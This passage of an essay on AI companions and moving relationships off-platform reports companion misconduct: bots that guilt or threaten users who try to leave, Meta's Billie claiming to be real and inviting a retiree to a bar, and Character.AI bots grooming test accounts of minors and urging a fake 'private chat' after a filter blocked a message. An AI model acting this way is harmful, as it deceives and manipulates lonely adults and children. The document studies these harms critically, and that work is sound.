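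Staying on a platform doesn't guarantee the same companion either. Other participants in that study lost partners when a platform updated its model or tightened its content rules, and one woman lost hers when the character's creator sold him. She wrote a farewell story so that he could leave properly. EshAlora argues that a rented companion can't last, because the company may fail or change the model. On this view, the only lasting companion is one that runs on the user's own drive from model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some developers publish their weights.

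One participant in Ma and colleagues' study already ran her AI partner locally. Marta could do the same with a published model, although Leo would have a new voice from the first day. No company could then read or sell the chats or switch Leo off, but his safeguards would no longer be maintained by a company. An adult can reasonably accept that trade, as long as someone has told her about it.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

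Exporting files doesn't help someone whose companion talks her out of leaving. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who were 18 to 25 when they began a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats.

One woman had an AI boyfriend on Character.AI who grew possessive and told her what to wear. When she tried to break up, he begged her to stay and wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew he wasn't a real person, but the threat scared her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. Another woman decided to delete Replika once her exams were over, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. A third had an AI boyfriend who blocked her during arguments. She used up her free messages for the day winning him back and then had to pay for more.

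Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design these companions to hold on to users. Their evidence for the behaviour is good, since much of it comes from the chats themselves, but their evidence for intent is weaker. The boyfriend who threatened suicide was a character that another user had based on a mentally ill figure in a book, so the threat may have come from the role. The sample is also small, some participants had already posted publicly about their relationships, and everyone chose which excerpts to share.

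A larger study suggests that such goodbyes are common. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School analysed 1,200 farewell exchanges on six popular companion apps. In 37.4% of the replies, the companion used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In a follow-up study, these tactics raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

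Users also take their companions' opinions seriously. When Ma and colleagues were recruiting participants, some people asked their AI partners whether to take part, and several then declined. If Leo tells Marta that another app would be a mistake, she may well believe him, and Leo's company profits if she does.

Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully. On the freedom view, they should accept a move the same way. When Marta says she is taking her chats elsewhere, Leo can say he enjoyed talking to her and tell her where to find the export button, but he shouldn't plead with her to stay.

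### Where the freedom stops

Critics can object that this freedom helps predators. An agent that sends a number whenever its user agrees would have sent James's number to Emma, the scammer who took him from Tinder to WhatsApp. Defenders of the freedom have to accept some cases like that. They answer that James could have typed the number himself in seconds, and that a specific warning would have reached him while he still had doubts. They also would not extend the freedom to everyone, and their exceptions largely follow Mill's.

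The clearest exception is for children, and the two positions hardly differ on it. A child's wish to move is not enough, whether the other party is a stranger or a chatbot. After Character.AI barred teenagers from talking to its chatbots, many went on Reddit to ask for alternatives, and the Bureau found small developers advertising to them there. Dennis Colley, who runs one such site, said its core users were "16 to 25, give or take". Many of these sites check age with a tick box. An assistant that helped a 15-year-old move her companion to one of them would be helping her leave behind the few protections she had.

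An AI can apply this exception only if it knows who is a child. Some participants in Ma and colleagues' study wanted stricter age checks, but they saw that these would mean collecting everyone's real identity, which many of them did not want to give. People who want to leave for privacy may object most to these checks.

Coercion is another exception. If Tom threatens to publish Priya's photographs unless she moves to Telegram, she isn't agreeing freely, and an agent that sends him her phone number is helping him coerce her. The agent should withhold the number and help her find support. Milder pressure is harder to judge. Someone who asks three times may be a bully or just keen, so the agent would do better to point out the pressure and ask Priya what she wants.

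Impaired judgement is the hardest exception to define. If Priya comes home drunk at two in the morning and wants to send a stranger her address, the agent can suggest waiting until breakfast, which would do her almost no harm. Infatuation is harder to treat as impairment. James was infatuated by the time he lost his money, but people mostly exchange numbers with someone they are attracted to. If attraction counted as impairment, people would have almost no freedom to take a relationship elsewhere.

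One solution is to let Priya set the test herself. In a calm week, she might tell her agent not to give anyone her number before a video call. If she then asks it to send the number to a man she has never seen, the agent can remind her of the rule and ask whether she wants to change it.

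## The case that an AI should never invite a user to meet or switch channels

Marta and Priya each want to move a relationship somewhere else. Harold asked for nothing. June proposed dinner on Friday and gave him an address, so an argument from people's freedom to choose doesn't obviously protect her invitation. The argument for forbidding AI-initiated invitations has four steps:

1. An AI has no body, so an invitation to meet it is false.
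2. Someone who believes the invitation may travel, spend money or keep secrets because of it.
3. That person gains nothing from it that an openly labelled story could not give.
4. The company that runs the AI can prevent such invitations cheaply.

If all four steps hold, a flat ban is reasonable even if very few users would ever act on an invitation. Whether they hold depends on what the AI proposes, which could be a physical meeting, a "more private" chat that doesn't exist, or a real channel that its operator runs, such as a phone line.

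### An invitation to dinner

June has no body, so she cannot be at the address. Her invitation is a proposal, which is neither true nor false, but it falsely implies that she can turn up. Characters in novels can invite each other to dinner without misleading readers, who know they are reading fiction. June doesn't tell Harold in her message that the dinner is fictional, so she misleads him if he doesn't already know.

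Such invitations can look convincing. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes test chats in which Meta's AI characters often suggested, without prompting, meeting a Reuters reporter in person and assured the reporter that they were real people. One of them, Big sis Billie, proposed a date at Blu33, an actual rooftop bar near Penn Station in Manhattan. A user who looked up the bar and found it might have taken that as a sign that Billie was real too.

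The second step requires only that some people act on an invitation, and at least one has. Thongbue Wongbandue, 76, died after a fall on his way to meet Billie. One death is not enough to estimate how often users set out, but on a service with many millions of users, even a very low rate would put people at risk.

Most of the disagreement is over the third step. June could write, "Let's pretend it's Friday and we have the table by the window," and then play out the evening. Harold would still get the flirting and conversation, which are all June can supply. He would stop believing that a woman is waiting for him, but he would lose that belief on Friday anyway, probably at a stranger's door. The third step is weaker for an adult who set up the fiction himself and wants June to always stay in it, because labeling the scene as pretend might spoil it for him.

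### Fifty hours of test chats

Adults posing as children have tested what AI companions propose to them. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, published in September 2025 with the campaign group Heat Initiative, describes about 50 hours of conversation with characters on Character.AI. The researchers created accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15. Each account gave the child's age except that of 12-year-old Olivia, which was registered to a 13-year-old because the service didn't accept anyone younger.

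For each child, the researchers chose ten bots that would appeal to someone of that age and had at least 5,000 earlier interactions. They talked to each bot for 15 minutes and stated the child's age within the first five. They then dropped the bots that gave only perfunctory replies and held conversations of 30 to 60 minutes with the remaining 26.

The researchers logged 669 harmful replies, about one every five minutes. They classed 296 as grooming and sexual exploitation, and 173 as emotional manipulation. The rest involved violence, mental health risks or hate speech. Each reply counted once, regardless of length.

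Two of the conversations are about meeting in person. Amir, 14, told a bot based on Gwen Stacy, a superhero from the Spider-Man stories, that he had trouble making friends. They agreed to watch a film together, and the bot agreed to text him its address so he could come over. After he left the chat, he received a notification in Gwen's name inviting him to do something that weekend. The bot later told him that Gwen was "just a phone call or text away" and gave him tips on hiding his phone at school so they could talk at lunch.

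The AI had no address to text the child. The summary of this chat doesn't make clear who first suggested the film night, but a child whose suggestion the AI accepts is in the same position as one it invited. The argument therefore has to cover an AI that accepts a meeting as well as one that proposes it.

Emma, 13, told a bot called Autism Therapist that she had lied to her parents about sleeping at a friend's house so that she could go to the apartment of an adult man she had met online. The bot replied, "I like the way you think!" and suggested what she might wear. Earlier, when the bot asked her age, the platform had stopped her from typing "13", although she had already given her age in the chat and it was on her account.

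This was probably the more dangerous of the two exchanges, because in real life a man would have been behind the door. A ban on AI-initiated invitations would not have prevented it, since the bot was encouraging a move that Emma had arranged with a human. She needed an AI that refused to help and urged her to tell a trusted adult, which is the protection for children proposed in the case for staying on the platform.

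These figures don't measure how often companions invite children to meet. The grooming category also covers flirting, excessive praise and non-sexual touching within the story, and the researchers didn't count invitations separately. The figures don't represent an average chat either. Both groups were campaigning for child safety, and their researchers chose the bots and spent the most time with the liveliest ones. They also raised some of the sensitive topics themselves. Amir, for example, suggested that a homework bot pose as a school friend when it messaged him, so his parents wouldn't worry. The groups tested no rival product, so Character.AI may have been better or worse than its competitors.

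The test does establish that popular bots sent these replies to accounts registered to minors, and the groups published the full transcripts. That is enough for the first step but only indirect evidence for the second, because the children were invented and nobody went anywhere in response.

### A private chat that did not exist

A bot called Sea Artist made another kind of invitation to Olivia, who said she was 12. The bot played Kai, a 21-year-old. When the conversation turned sexual, the platform's filter blocked one of Kai's messages. Kai then asked her to move to a "private chat" and told her how to do it in her browser. Although she was already in a private chat, Kai kept pressing and wrote that the other one was "exactly the same, but it's private".

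ParentsTogether Action compares this to the way a predator moves a child from a public app to a channel where nobody is checking. The wording is very similar, but a human predator escapes the first platform's moderators, whereas the same company would have been running Kai in any window Olivia opened. The harm would have come from what she believed. A child who thinks a chat is secret may write things there that she would otherwise keep to herself. She may also learn from a character she likes that such a request is normal, and then hear it from a person.

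The campaigners wonder whether the bot's training data included predatory conversations. We can't tell from the transcript, because a model trained on a lot of romantic fiction and online chat could produce the same line. There is no sign that anyone at the company planned it.

Adults hear false promises of privacy too. In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and other organisations asked for an investigation into "therapy bots" on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, complaining that the bots falsely claimed to be licensed and to keep what users told them confidential.

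Here the invitation is false because no such chat exists, so the argument doesn't need the premise about bodies. By Kai's own account, Olivia would have gained nothing by moving. A user can enjoy a story with a secret cave or a locked room without any false belief about who can read her messages.

### What prevention costs

Kai's conversation also bears on the fourth step. Character.AI already had a filter, which stopped the sexual message but let through the request to move off-platform. A rule against such requests would be hard to write because invitations are common in fiction. Another bot in the test, playing a pirate called Zoro, agreed with Emma to run away and live on a ship. A filter that blocked every "meet me at the harbour" would ruin most adventure stories, and one that looked only for street addresses would have missed Billie's rooftop bar.

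A better method is to train or instruct the model never to present a meeting as something that will happen outside the story, and to drop the story when a user seems to be making real plans. The operator has to do this in the model that all its characters share, because no company could check each character by hand. Character.AI hosted some 18 million, mostly written by users, and when the researchers published one of their own, it went live at once, apparently without a safety review. Such an instruction will sometimes fail, but it would cost very little compared with running the service.

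The larger cost may be to revenue. One contributor to Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* observed that replies which break the illusion work against a company's interest in engagement and growth. Meta's conduct fits that explanation. Its internal standards put no limit on proposing real-life meetings, and Horwitz found Billie still suggesting dates four months after Wongbandue's death. "Cheaply" in the fourth step therefore has to mean cheap to build, since a company may still lose money by stopping the invitations. But money earned from users who wrongly expect a meeting is a poor reason to allow them.

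Character.AI chose a different remedy, announcing in October 2025 that it would no longer let anyone under 18 "engage in open-ended chat with AI". NCOSE, a group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, quotes the announcement in *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots* (2025). The company also promised age checks to keep minors from opening adult accounts. Minors were to lose open chat by the end of November and got "stories" instead, in which they choose between paths through an illustrated plot. According to ParentsTogether's *Character AI just became the first major AI chatbot platform*, the company then checked ages on existing children's accounts but not on new adult ones, so a child could still get in by lying about her age.

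For a child whom the checks catch, this goes further than a ban on invitations because it leaves no open conversation in which an invitation could come up, but it does nothing for Harold. Robert Mahari of Stanford, another contributor to Tech Policy Press, pointed out that anyone who is lonely is potentially vulnerable, and worried that focusing on age limits would leave adults with little protection.

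The remedy also depends on who owns the company. Fairplay's *Statement on Character.AI’s Pledge to Prevent Kids from Using Its Chatbots* (2025) described the announcement as promising but called for laws to back it, because technology companies under pressure had usually failed to keep such promises. A year later Character.AI was bankrupt. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, made another promise, describing the new owner as committed to upholding the platform's safety standards.

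### When the channel is real

Suppose Leo's company has set up a phone line, and Leo writes to Marta, "You could ring me from the train." The offer is real, Marta doesn't have to travel, and she gets something the text app can't give her. The first and third steps of the argument therefore fail, and the second has to rest on other harms, such as call charges or lost hours. Anyone who wants to forbid this invitation needs further premises.

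One reason is that the company gains when Marta uses Leo more, so his suggestion is partly an advertisement, and it reaches her in the voice of someone she is fond of. Alison Lee, a former Meta researcher who now works at the Rithm Project, a nonprofit concerned with young people's relationships, told Horwitz that the best way to sustain usage is "to prey on our deepest desires to be seen". In the Character.AI test, when Olivia stopped answering a bot that played her art teacher, she got several emails asking her to come back. Amir got notifications in which a character grew impatient with him for staying away. These are real channels, and the company used them to reach children who had closed the app. The adult researchers, who knew they were talking to bots, all felt some compulsion to go on longer than they had intended.

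Another premise is that the phone line protects Marta less than the app does, because it lacks some of the app's safeguards. This varies by company, so someone has to check each time.

A third is that Marta doesn't need to hear about the line from Leo. The company could put a notice in the app's settings with the price of a call and the rules that apply, and she would learn everything useful without any appeal to her feelings. This restores a version of the third step, that the invitation gives her nothing a plain notice couldn't. The point is fair, though weaker than the original. Many people never open the settings, and if Marta complains about typing on a crowded train, a companion that mentions the phone line is being helpful.

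These premises make a good case against sending such invitations to children, and ParentsTogether Action asks companies not to send minors messages meant to bring them back. For adults, the premises hold for only some companies. It is hard to object to an AI mentioning a free line with the same safeguards once to a user who would like it, so "never" is too strong for this kind of invitation.

### How EPIC and the Rithm Project see it

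The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy organisation in Washington, treats chatbots as "products, not people" and compares a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire. On this view, June's invitation is a defect. The company is answerable if Harold gets hurt, and nobody has to work out what June meant or whether she can lie.

In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), who work at EPIC, describe Billie's claim to be human, the address she gave and her plan to meet as "lies", but they blame Meta's design. The company gave Billie a blue check mark and a realistic photograph, and placed her among users' private messages, where people expect to find other people. A warning that she was an AI appeared at the top, but a few messages pushed it off the screen. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji want regulators to require risk assessments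 that outside experts can examine.

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model law that EPIC wrote with two other groups, and two members of Congress introduced a federal bill based on it in July 2026. The model law would prohibit companies from implying that a user's chats are confidential, which would probably cover Kai's private chat. For minors, companies would have to disable any feature that creates an unreasonable risk of emotional dependence, which might include the notifications. The model law's transparency and design rules don't mention invitations to meet. Harold's main protection would be a notice that June is a chatbot, which he would see before she wrote anything, every hour after that, and whenever he asked whether she was real.

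In testimony to the Maryland legislature, EPIC (2026) itself called such notices important but "far from sufficient". It also warned that a broad ban on what chatbots may write could violate the free speech protections in the US Constitution. It argued that a state faces less legal risk when it regulates clearly harmful output that the company wouldn't claim as its own speech. A company would probably disown a false street address that a user took for a real one, but it might well defend a dinner scene in a romance as creative work. By this reasoning, a law against AIs claiming they can physically meet someone is more likely to survive in court than a law against invitations in general.

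The Rithm Project is more interested in how an AI affects a user's other relationships. Its *Five Principles for Prosocial AI*, drafted with young people, technologists and mental health professionals, distinguishes AI that supports human connection from AI that replaces it. Lee doesn't object to people using chatbots for advice or to vent. Her group surveyed 2,400 Americans aged 13 to 24, and she reports in Esade's *Why future tech needs to be more pro-social* (2026) that many of those who turned to AI for friendship and emotional support had healthy social lives. This is a reason not to assume that everyone who receives an invitation like June's is isolated or easily fooled.

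One of the five principles, "transparent artificiality", requires an AI to make clear that it is a tool and not a sentient companion. June's dinner invitation and Gwen's promise of an address both violate it. The group's guidelines for children's chatbots also caution against bots that pretend to be real people or claim a special connection with the user. A phone line that Leo openly describes as a way to talk to an AI would comply with the principle.

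According to another principle, "real-world transfer", what people learn from an AI should help them in their offline lives. June could follow it by suggesting that Harold have dinner with his sister on Friday. A ban on AI-initiated invitations would still allow this, because Harold would be meeting his sister rather than June.

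## The case for companions that play a role and reach out

Suppose Harold knows that June is software. He chose her, wrote half her life story, and is looking forward to losing an argument with her about the menu on Friday. Her invitation is then part of a role-play, and reminding him that she has no body would spoil the evening without teaching him anything. Companion developers and many of their users think an AI should be free to play that role. They would also let June text him on Friday afternoon to ask what he is wearing.

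### Dates, weddings and imagined trips

People in AI relationships describe doing much of what other couples do. One man whom Ma and colleagues interviewed started talking to an AI out of curiosity and soon "went on dates" with her. A woman ordered the rings her AI partner had picked out and held a marriage ceremony. Another man was trying for a baby with his companion on the app Nomi, and had marked her next period on his calendar. Though deep in the story, he still understood the product, and explained that any children could only be background characters because Nomi doesn't allow underage companions. Many members of the Reddit community studied in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) likewise embrace the contradictions of such a relationship instead of trying to resolve them.

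Chen and Hiniker describe a woman who felt lonely on a trip and sent her companion a photo of the place. He recommended a Hunan restaurant nearby, and she later found it. When she asked how he knew it, he said he had eaten there on a business trip with colleagues. She knew he had made this up, but at that moment she no longer felt lonely. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a second paper on the same 16 people, reports that she also felt real loss when she saw something beautiful, because he could not be there.

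Role-play also lets people practise things that frighten them. One Character.AI user quoted in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) acted out situations that had triggered mental health episodes, because nobody could get hurt. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study called her AI relationship "a trial run" and credited the AI's pep talks with helping her make friends at college.

The case is strongest for people with little other company. Tait's *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (2026) quotes Vera, who has an autoimmune disorder, a husband who works a lot, and friends and family in another country. She said she could talk to herself, the dogs or the chatbot. Rob turned to an AI while caring for two sick relatives, and said he would have gone to lunch with a good friend if anyone had offered. He sometimes talks to his companion aloud while driving, which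 is roughly what Marta wants to do on the train. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, found that companions ease loneliness, though this is better evidence for the conversations than for unprompted messages.

Some users would not call any of this fiction. Wang, Pang and Hui (2025), in *'My Dataset of Love'*, interviewed 12 people who were dating AIs. One woman had several partners and treated each chat as a separate world. Another rejected the word role-play because she thought feelings in role-play go to a fictional character, and hers went to the AI itself. The defence that it is all fiction fits the first woman much better. The second may understand clearly what an AI is, but if her partner suggests meeting, she has no story in which to treat the suggestion as pretend.

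### When a character breaks role

A romantic role-play doesn't work well if the companion says it is a language model every time dinner comes up. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained to managers that safety restrictions had made the company's chatbots boring, according to two people who spoke to Horwitz.

Some users find the interruptions painful. A man whose companion ran on ChatGPT told Chen and Hiniker that it "feels really bad to suddenly realize" mid-conversation that you are talking to an AI. When a woman declared her love to her companion on DeepSeek, it kept telling her to love someone in the real world. This hurt her each time, and she argued with it for three or four days until it agreed to the relationship.

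These accounts support both sides. The reminders hurt, and the woman got around hers anyway. But a man who suddenly realizes he is talking to an AI had forgotten that for a while, and an invitation to dinner could have misled him during that time.

A companion can also stay in character without implying that it can meet the user in person. One man in the same study sent his companion photos of the terrible staff meals at his job, and she replied, "Oh, how I wish I could cook for you." He knew she was virtual and was deeply moved, and the line works as romance because she can't cook for him. Another companion promised a woman that he would find her right away if he came into the real world, and she concluded that he probably did love her. June could follow the first example and say she wishes she could be at the restaurant, which would keep the mood and give Harold no reason to book a taxi.

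### How a companion writes first

A language model produces text only when a program calls it, so a companion that messages its user first needs other software to trigger that call. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code of 12 open-source projects, including four companions and four task assistants, and interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions.

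The process begins with a trigger, which can be a date, such as Marta's birthday or a job interview she mentioned, a timer, or a stretch of silence. A companion add-on called dylan-heartbeat wakes its model after a set period without a message. Another program, pulse, wakes the model regularly and lets it choose between exploring, making something, writing to the user and resting.

The program then gives the model context, such as stored memories and the time, and the model drafts a message or decides against one. pulse includes how long the user has been away, so that the model doesn't answer a days-old remark as if it were new.

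A companion's message can arrive as an app notification, a text, an email or a phone call in a synthetic voice. A notification usually shows the app's name, while a text from Leo may appear between one from Marta's sister and one from her dentist.

Before Leo messages Marta, the program should check that she has agreed to the channel, hours, purpose and frequency. The projects differ in how firmly they enforce such limits. The companion N.E.K.O stops contacting the user for a while after they say goodbye, and its model cannot override that. In dylan-heartbeat, whatever the model writes goes to the user's phone unless it includes a specific marker for staying silent, so leaving out the marker by mistake sends an unintended message.

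They also handle refusals differently. If the user turns down a game, N.E.K.O waits longer before suggesting another. The companion app Miru writes the user's responses to earlier messages into its notes on the relationship, and Feng and colleagues found no code that shows the user those notes. If Marta tells Leo not to text her at work, her request should become a setting she can see and change, because a hidden note that she has become distant could affect how he treats her for months. Feng and colleagues recommend that programs store refusals as fixed rules and stay silent unless the model clearly decides to write. The researchers read the code without running it, and commercial apps may work differently.

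One of the women interviewed explains why people want a companion that acts unprompted. She had mentioned in passing that she regretted never attending a certain school. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion looked up the school's website on his own. She had set the timer herself, but she felt that he had chosen what to do with the time, and she was "really moved". Her technical knowledge didn't weaken the feeling, so explaining how outreach works probably won't keep users from reading too much into it.

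### Messages people asked for and messages that win them back

If Marta asks Leo to text her at eight each evening about her tablets, his message is a service she asked for. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study said her companion's nudging had made her take her medication much more regularly. An isolated person might also ask for a good-morning message just because nobody else sends one.

Other messages serve mainly to bring back someone who has stopped using the app. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) tested five popular companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) in November 2025 and recorded what each did after 4 and 25 hours without use. All five encouraged regular visits, for example with daily rewards, notifications or a character who expressed worry about the user's absence. Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for turning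 on notifications. Linky also sent many unsolicited messages and didn't make clear which came from AI characters and which from other users.

Rauh and colleagues measured what the apps did to a new user, but did not test how many real users came back. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of AI companions, reports that users answered 96 of the 428 messages a companion sent unprompted (22.4%) within an hour. They answered 72.6% of the messages it sent in reply to something they had written. The system generated 56,289 candidate thoughts for unprompted messages and expressed only 441 of them.

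The comparison makes replies look more effective than they are, because someone who has just written is already on their phone. An unanswered message may still be welcome, since one like "good luck today" doesn't need a response. The figures also combine several kinds of trigger, so they can't show how well messages aimed at lapsed users work. They do suggest that most unprompted messages don't start a conversation, which weakens any claim that users are generally waiting for them.

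Some outreach works against the isolated people it is supposed to help. When one woman in Chen and Hiniker's study visited her human boyfriend, her AI companion sent notifications asking why she was with a person instead of with it, and added, "I could be better." She was not lonely that day, and the messages competed with her boyfriend for her attention.

Defenders of outreach can give up unrequested messages to people who have closed the app, along with the guilt-laden farewells some apps use, without weakening their case. They argue from what users want, and someone who closes an app without asking for messages has given no sign of wanting them. Developers would lose some revenue, but lonely users would still get every message they had asked for.

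### What Meta's standards allowed

Meta gave its characters more freedom than this argument supports. Its "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages, defined what chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. Meta's legal, policy and technology teams and its chief ethicist approved the document, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025). Meta made changes after Reuters asked about the document in August 2025.

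| Conduct | In the standards | After Reuters asked |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic or sensual talk with a child | Allowed | Removed |
| Romantic role-play with an adult | Allowed | Unchanged |
| Giving false information | Allowed | Unchanged |
| Telling a user the bot is a real person | No restriction | No change announced |
| Proposing a meeting in real life | No restriction | No change announced |

Meta's standards included "I take your hand, guiding you to the bed" among their examples of acceptable role-play with a minor. A Meta spokesman told Horwitz that such examples were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and that Meta was revising the standards.

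At the end of August, Meta announced that it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers, or have romantic conversations with them. The Decoder reports that teenagers would also lose access to characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl". Meta called these changes interim and promised more permanent ones. It had not released a revised version of the standards, and none of the changes it announced that month would have stopped a character from telling an adult that it was real or inviting him to a bar.

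The defence of role-play applies only to the second row of the table. An adult who wants a love story can have one without the other four permissions. Thongbue Wongbandue, the man who died after setting out to meet Big sis Billie, never asked for romantic role-play. His first message was the letter "T", apparently a typing error, and she began flirting after that. He later asked repeatedly whether she was real, and she told him she was.

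### What this side offers confused users

Critics can point out that some users do believe the fiction. Four of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants wondered whether they could one day share a reality with their companion, in this life or the next, or firmly believed that they could. One was cycling home in tears when he thought he heard something and pulled over to look for his companion. Defenders of role-play accept that such users exist and propose four remedies that would leave the fiction available to everyone else.

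One is a label that always shows on screen that June is an AI, so she doesn't have to mention it in the middle of dinner. Billie had the letters "AI" in small type under her name, but her blue check mark suggested the opposite. A serious label would have to be permanent, and nothing around it should contradict it.

Another option is to restrict immersive romance to adults. Of the 14 platforms that Ma and colleagues checked in 2025, five had an app-store age limit of only 12. Five had an underage mode, which lets a guardian lock adult content with a password. Excluding teenagers has a drawback, because fiction can help them too. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companions, quotes a user who found it easier to describe panic through a scene than to explain it to someone directly. But the paper also found that users sometimes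 mixed memories of their chats with memories of offline events, which is a good reason to treat teenagers differently.

Under opt-in role-play, a character starts as a plain AI and flirts, proposes dates or sends unprompted messages only after the user turns those behaviors on, so Wongbandue's stray letter would not have set any of them off. Users also need to know what they are choosing. The woman whose companion threatened suicide when she tried to leave had not read the book he came from, and a short description of his character could have warned her.

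The last remedy is for the companion to leave the role when a user seems to believe it. If Harold asks which train to catch, June should tell him that she is an AI, that nobody will be at the address and that he shouldn't travel. She can then offer to have the dinner in the chat. A companion should also say she is an AI when a user asks "are you real?" and seems sincere. If he is only playing, one dull sentence will barely interrupt the game. But the companion can only respond to what the user writes, and the man who stopped his bicycle wrote nothing to her before he started looking.

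Some adults will ask in advance for a companion that never leaves the role. On this view, the companion should honor that request through any number of imagined dinners, but should leave the role if the user asks about trains to come and meet it.

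## How much a request to switch channels says about danger

When Tom asks for Priya's number, her agent has to judge how likely he is to be a fraudster. That depends on how often fraudsters make this request, how often everyone else does, and how common fraudsters are. Survey data on these rates is incomplete and mostly covers victims and children.

### Requests that children receive

The most direct figure comes from early 2021, when Thorn, an American nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 US minors aged 9 to 17. In Thorn's *Online Grooming* (2022), 65% said that someone they knew only online had invited them to move from a public chat to a private conversation on a different platform. Fewer, 40%, said they believed someone online had approached them to try to befriend and manipulate them.

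At least 25% of the children must therefore have received an invitation to move without noticing a manipulator. Some may have missed one, but many of these invitations were probably ordinary. A third of the children counted people they had met online among their closest friends, and 70% talked with online-only contacts about shared interests such as games. Two children who meet in one game need another channel if they want to keep talking while they play a different one.

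Adelaide University and its partners covered a wider range of messages in a newer online survey of roughly 300 Australian children aged 10 to 17. Their sample broadly reflected the Australian population, but they did not intend it to give national estimates. InDaily's *Do your parents check your phone?* (2026) reports that the survey ran in November and December 2024, a year before Australia's social media ban took effect, and that 66% of the children had received grooming-related messages from a stranger. Almost a third had received direct requests for sexual information or interactions. Around one in five said someone they knew only online had asked them for photos or videos of themselves or asked to meet in person.

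The university lists "Let's move to a different platform" among messages that can form part of grooming, along with "What school do you go to?" and "We have so much in common", but its announcement has no separate figure for the request to move. Children often send each other messages like these, and the survey counted them from any online stranger, including other children, so the 66% doesn't measure how many children an adult tried to groom. Katie Logos, who led the study, says the broad definition is one reason the figure is higher than the 5 to 30% in most earlier research.

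eSafety's *Digital use and risk* used a narrower definition at almost the same time and found a much lower figure. It analyses the answers of 2,629 children aged 10 to 15 to a nationally representative survey that ran from December 2024 to February 2025. About one in seven reported grooming-type behaviour, which included questions about their private parts and requests for nude images. eSafety's definition covers only behaviour by adults or by children at least four years older. An AI that treated every message on Adelaide's list as a sign of danger would interrupt many harmless conversations.

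### Where scams on adults begin and move

For adults, recent surveys measure scams better than they measure requests to switch channels. *Romance Scams Put Millions of Adults 50-plus at Risk* (2026), from AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reports that 9% of Americans aged 50 and over had made a romantic connection online with someone who then asked for money or cryptocurrency. The figure was 13% for people aged 50 to 64 and 5% for older people. AARP surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,008 adults in November 2025. The scams most often began on dating apps (63%), social media (42%) and messaging apps (21%).

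This 9% is a share of people, but Priya's agent needs the scam rate among matches. Someone who dates online may talk to dozens of people over the years. If everyone in the survey had talked to 50 possible partners, a scam rate of about 0.2% per partner would have produced the same result. Many people over 50 have never dated online, so the rate among actual matches could be higher.

In a master's thesis at Boston University, *Modus operandi and blockchain analysis of romance scams*, Lim (2025) followed individual cases from one channel to the next. Lim started with 783 reports on Chainabuse, a website where people report cryptocurrency fraud, and kept 107 romance scams with payment details that could be checked. Contact began on a dating app in 32 cases, including nine on Tinder and eight on Hinge, and on social media in 30. The other 45 reports didn't include this information.

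Lim recorded a move to a messaging app in 28 cases, or 26%. Of these, 16 were to WhatsApp and five to Telegram. A report that didn't mention a messaging app counted as no move, so 26% is a minimum. Victims were describing how they lost their money, and many may not have thought the change of app worth mentioning.

*Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a system in which language models play potential victims and keep real scammers talking, so its findings don't depend on what victims remember. The scammers tried to move to an encrypted messenger in about a third of conversations. Those conversations began on social platforms, so the figure may not fit dating apps. Some conversations may also have ended before the scammer asked to move.

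### Why a victim figure is not a risk

Even if a survey found that every romance scam victim had been asked to switch channels, it would not show that such a request is dangerous, because honest people might ask just as often. Every victim probably received a friendly greeting too, as did everyone who met an honest person.

Leger's *Online Sexual Abuse Among Canadian Teens* reports that 86% of the harmed teenagers were harmed in private messaging spaces. Teenagers also use private messages to talk to their friends, so this doesn't mean that a private message has an 86% chance of being harmful. To estimate the risk of a request to switch channels from the share of victims who received one, we also need to know how many harmless people make the same request.

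An example shows how much this matters. All the percentages in it are assumptions, because no survey above measured them for dating matches. Of 1,000 matches on a dating site, 20 are scammers and 980 are honest. Ninety per cent of the scammers ask to move to another channel, and so do 40% of the honest people. That makes 18 scammers and 392 honest people who ask, so the chance that a person who asks is a scammer is

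18 / (18 + 392) = 4.4%.

The request has roughly doubled the risk from 2%, but about 96 of every 100 people who ask are still honest.

Now suppose the person also demands secrecy, for example by telling Priya not to mention him to her friends, and that 60% of scammers and 3% of honest people do this. Later he starts to talk about investments, as 80% of scammers and 1% of honest people do in this example. The table shows how many of the original 1,000 matches remain at each step.

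| What the person has done | Scammers | Honest people | Chance of a scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Asked to move | 18 | 392 | 4.4% |
| Also demanded secrecy | 10.8 | 11.8 | 48% |
| Also talked about investing | 8.6 | 0.1 | 99% |

### The independence assumption

The calculation assumes that the signs are independent among honest people and among scammers. In each group, people who ask to switch channels must be no more likely than the rest to demand secrecy or talk about investing.

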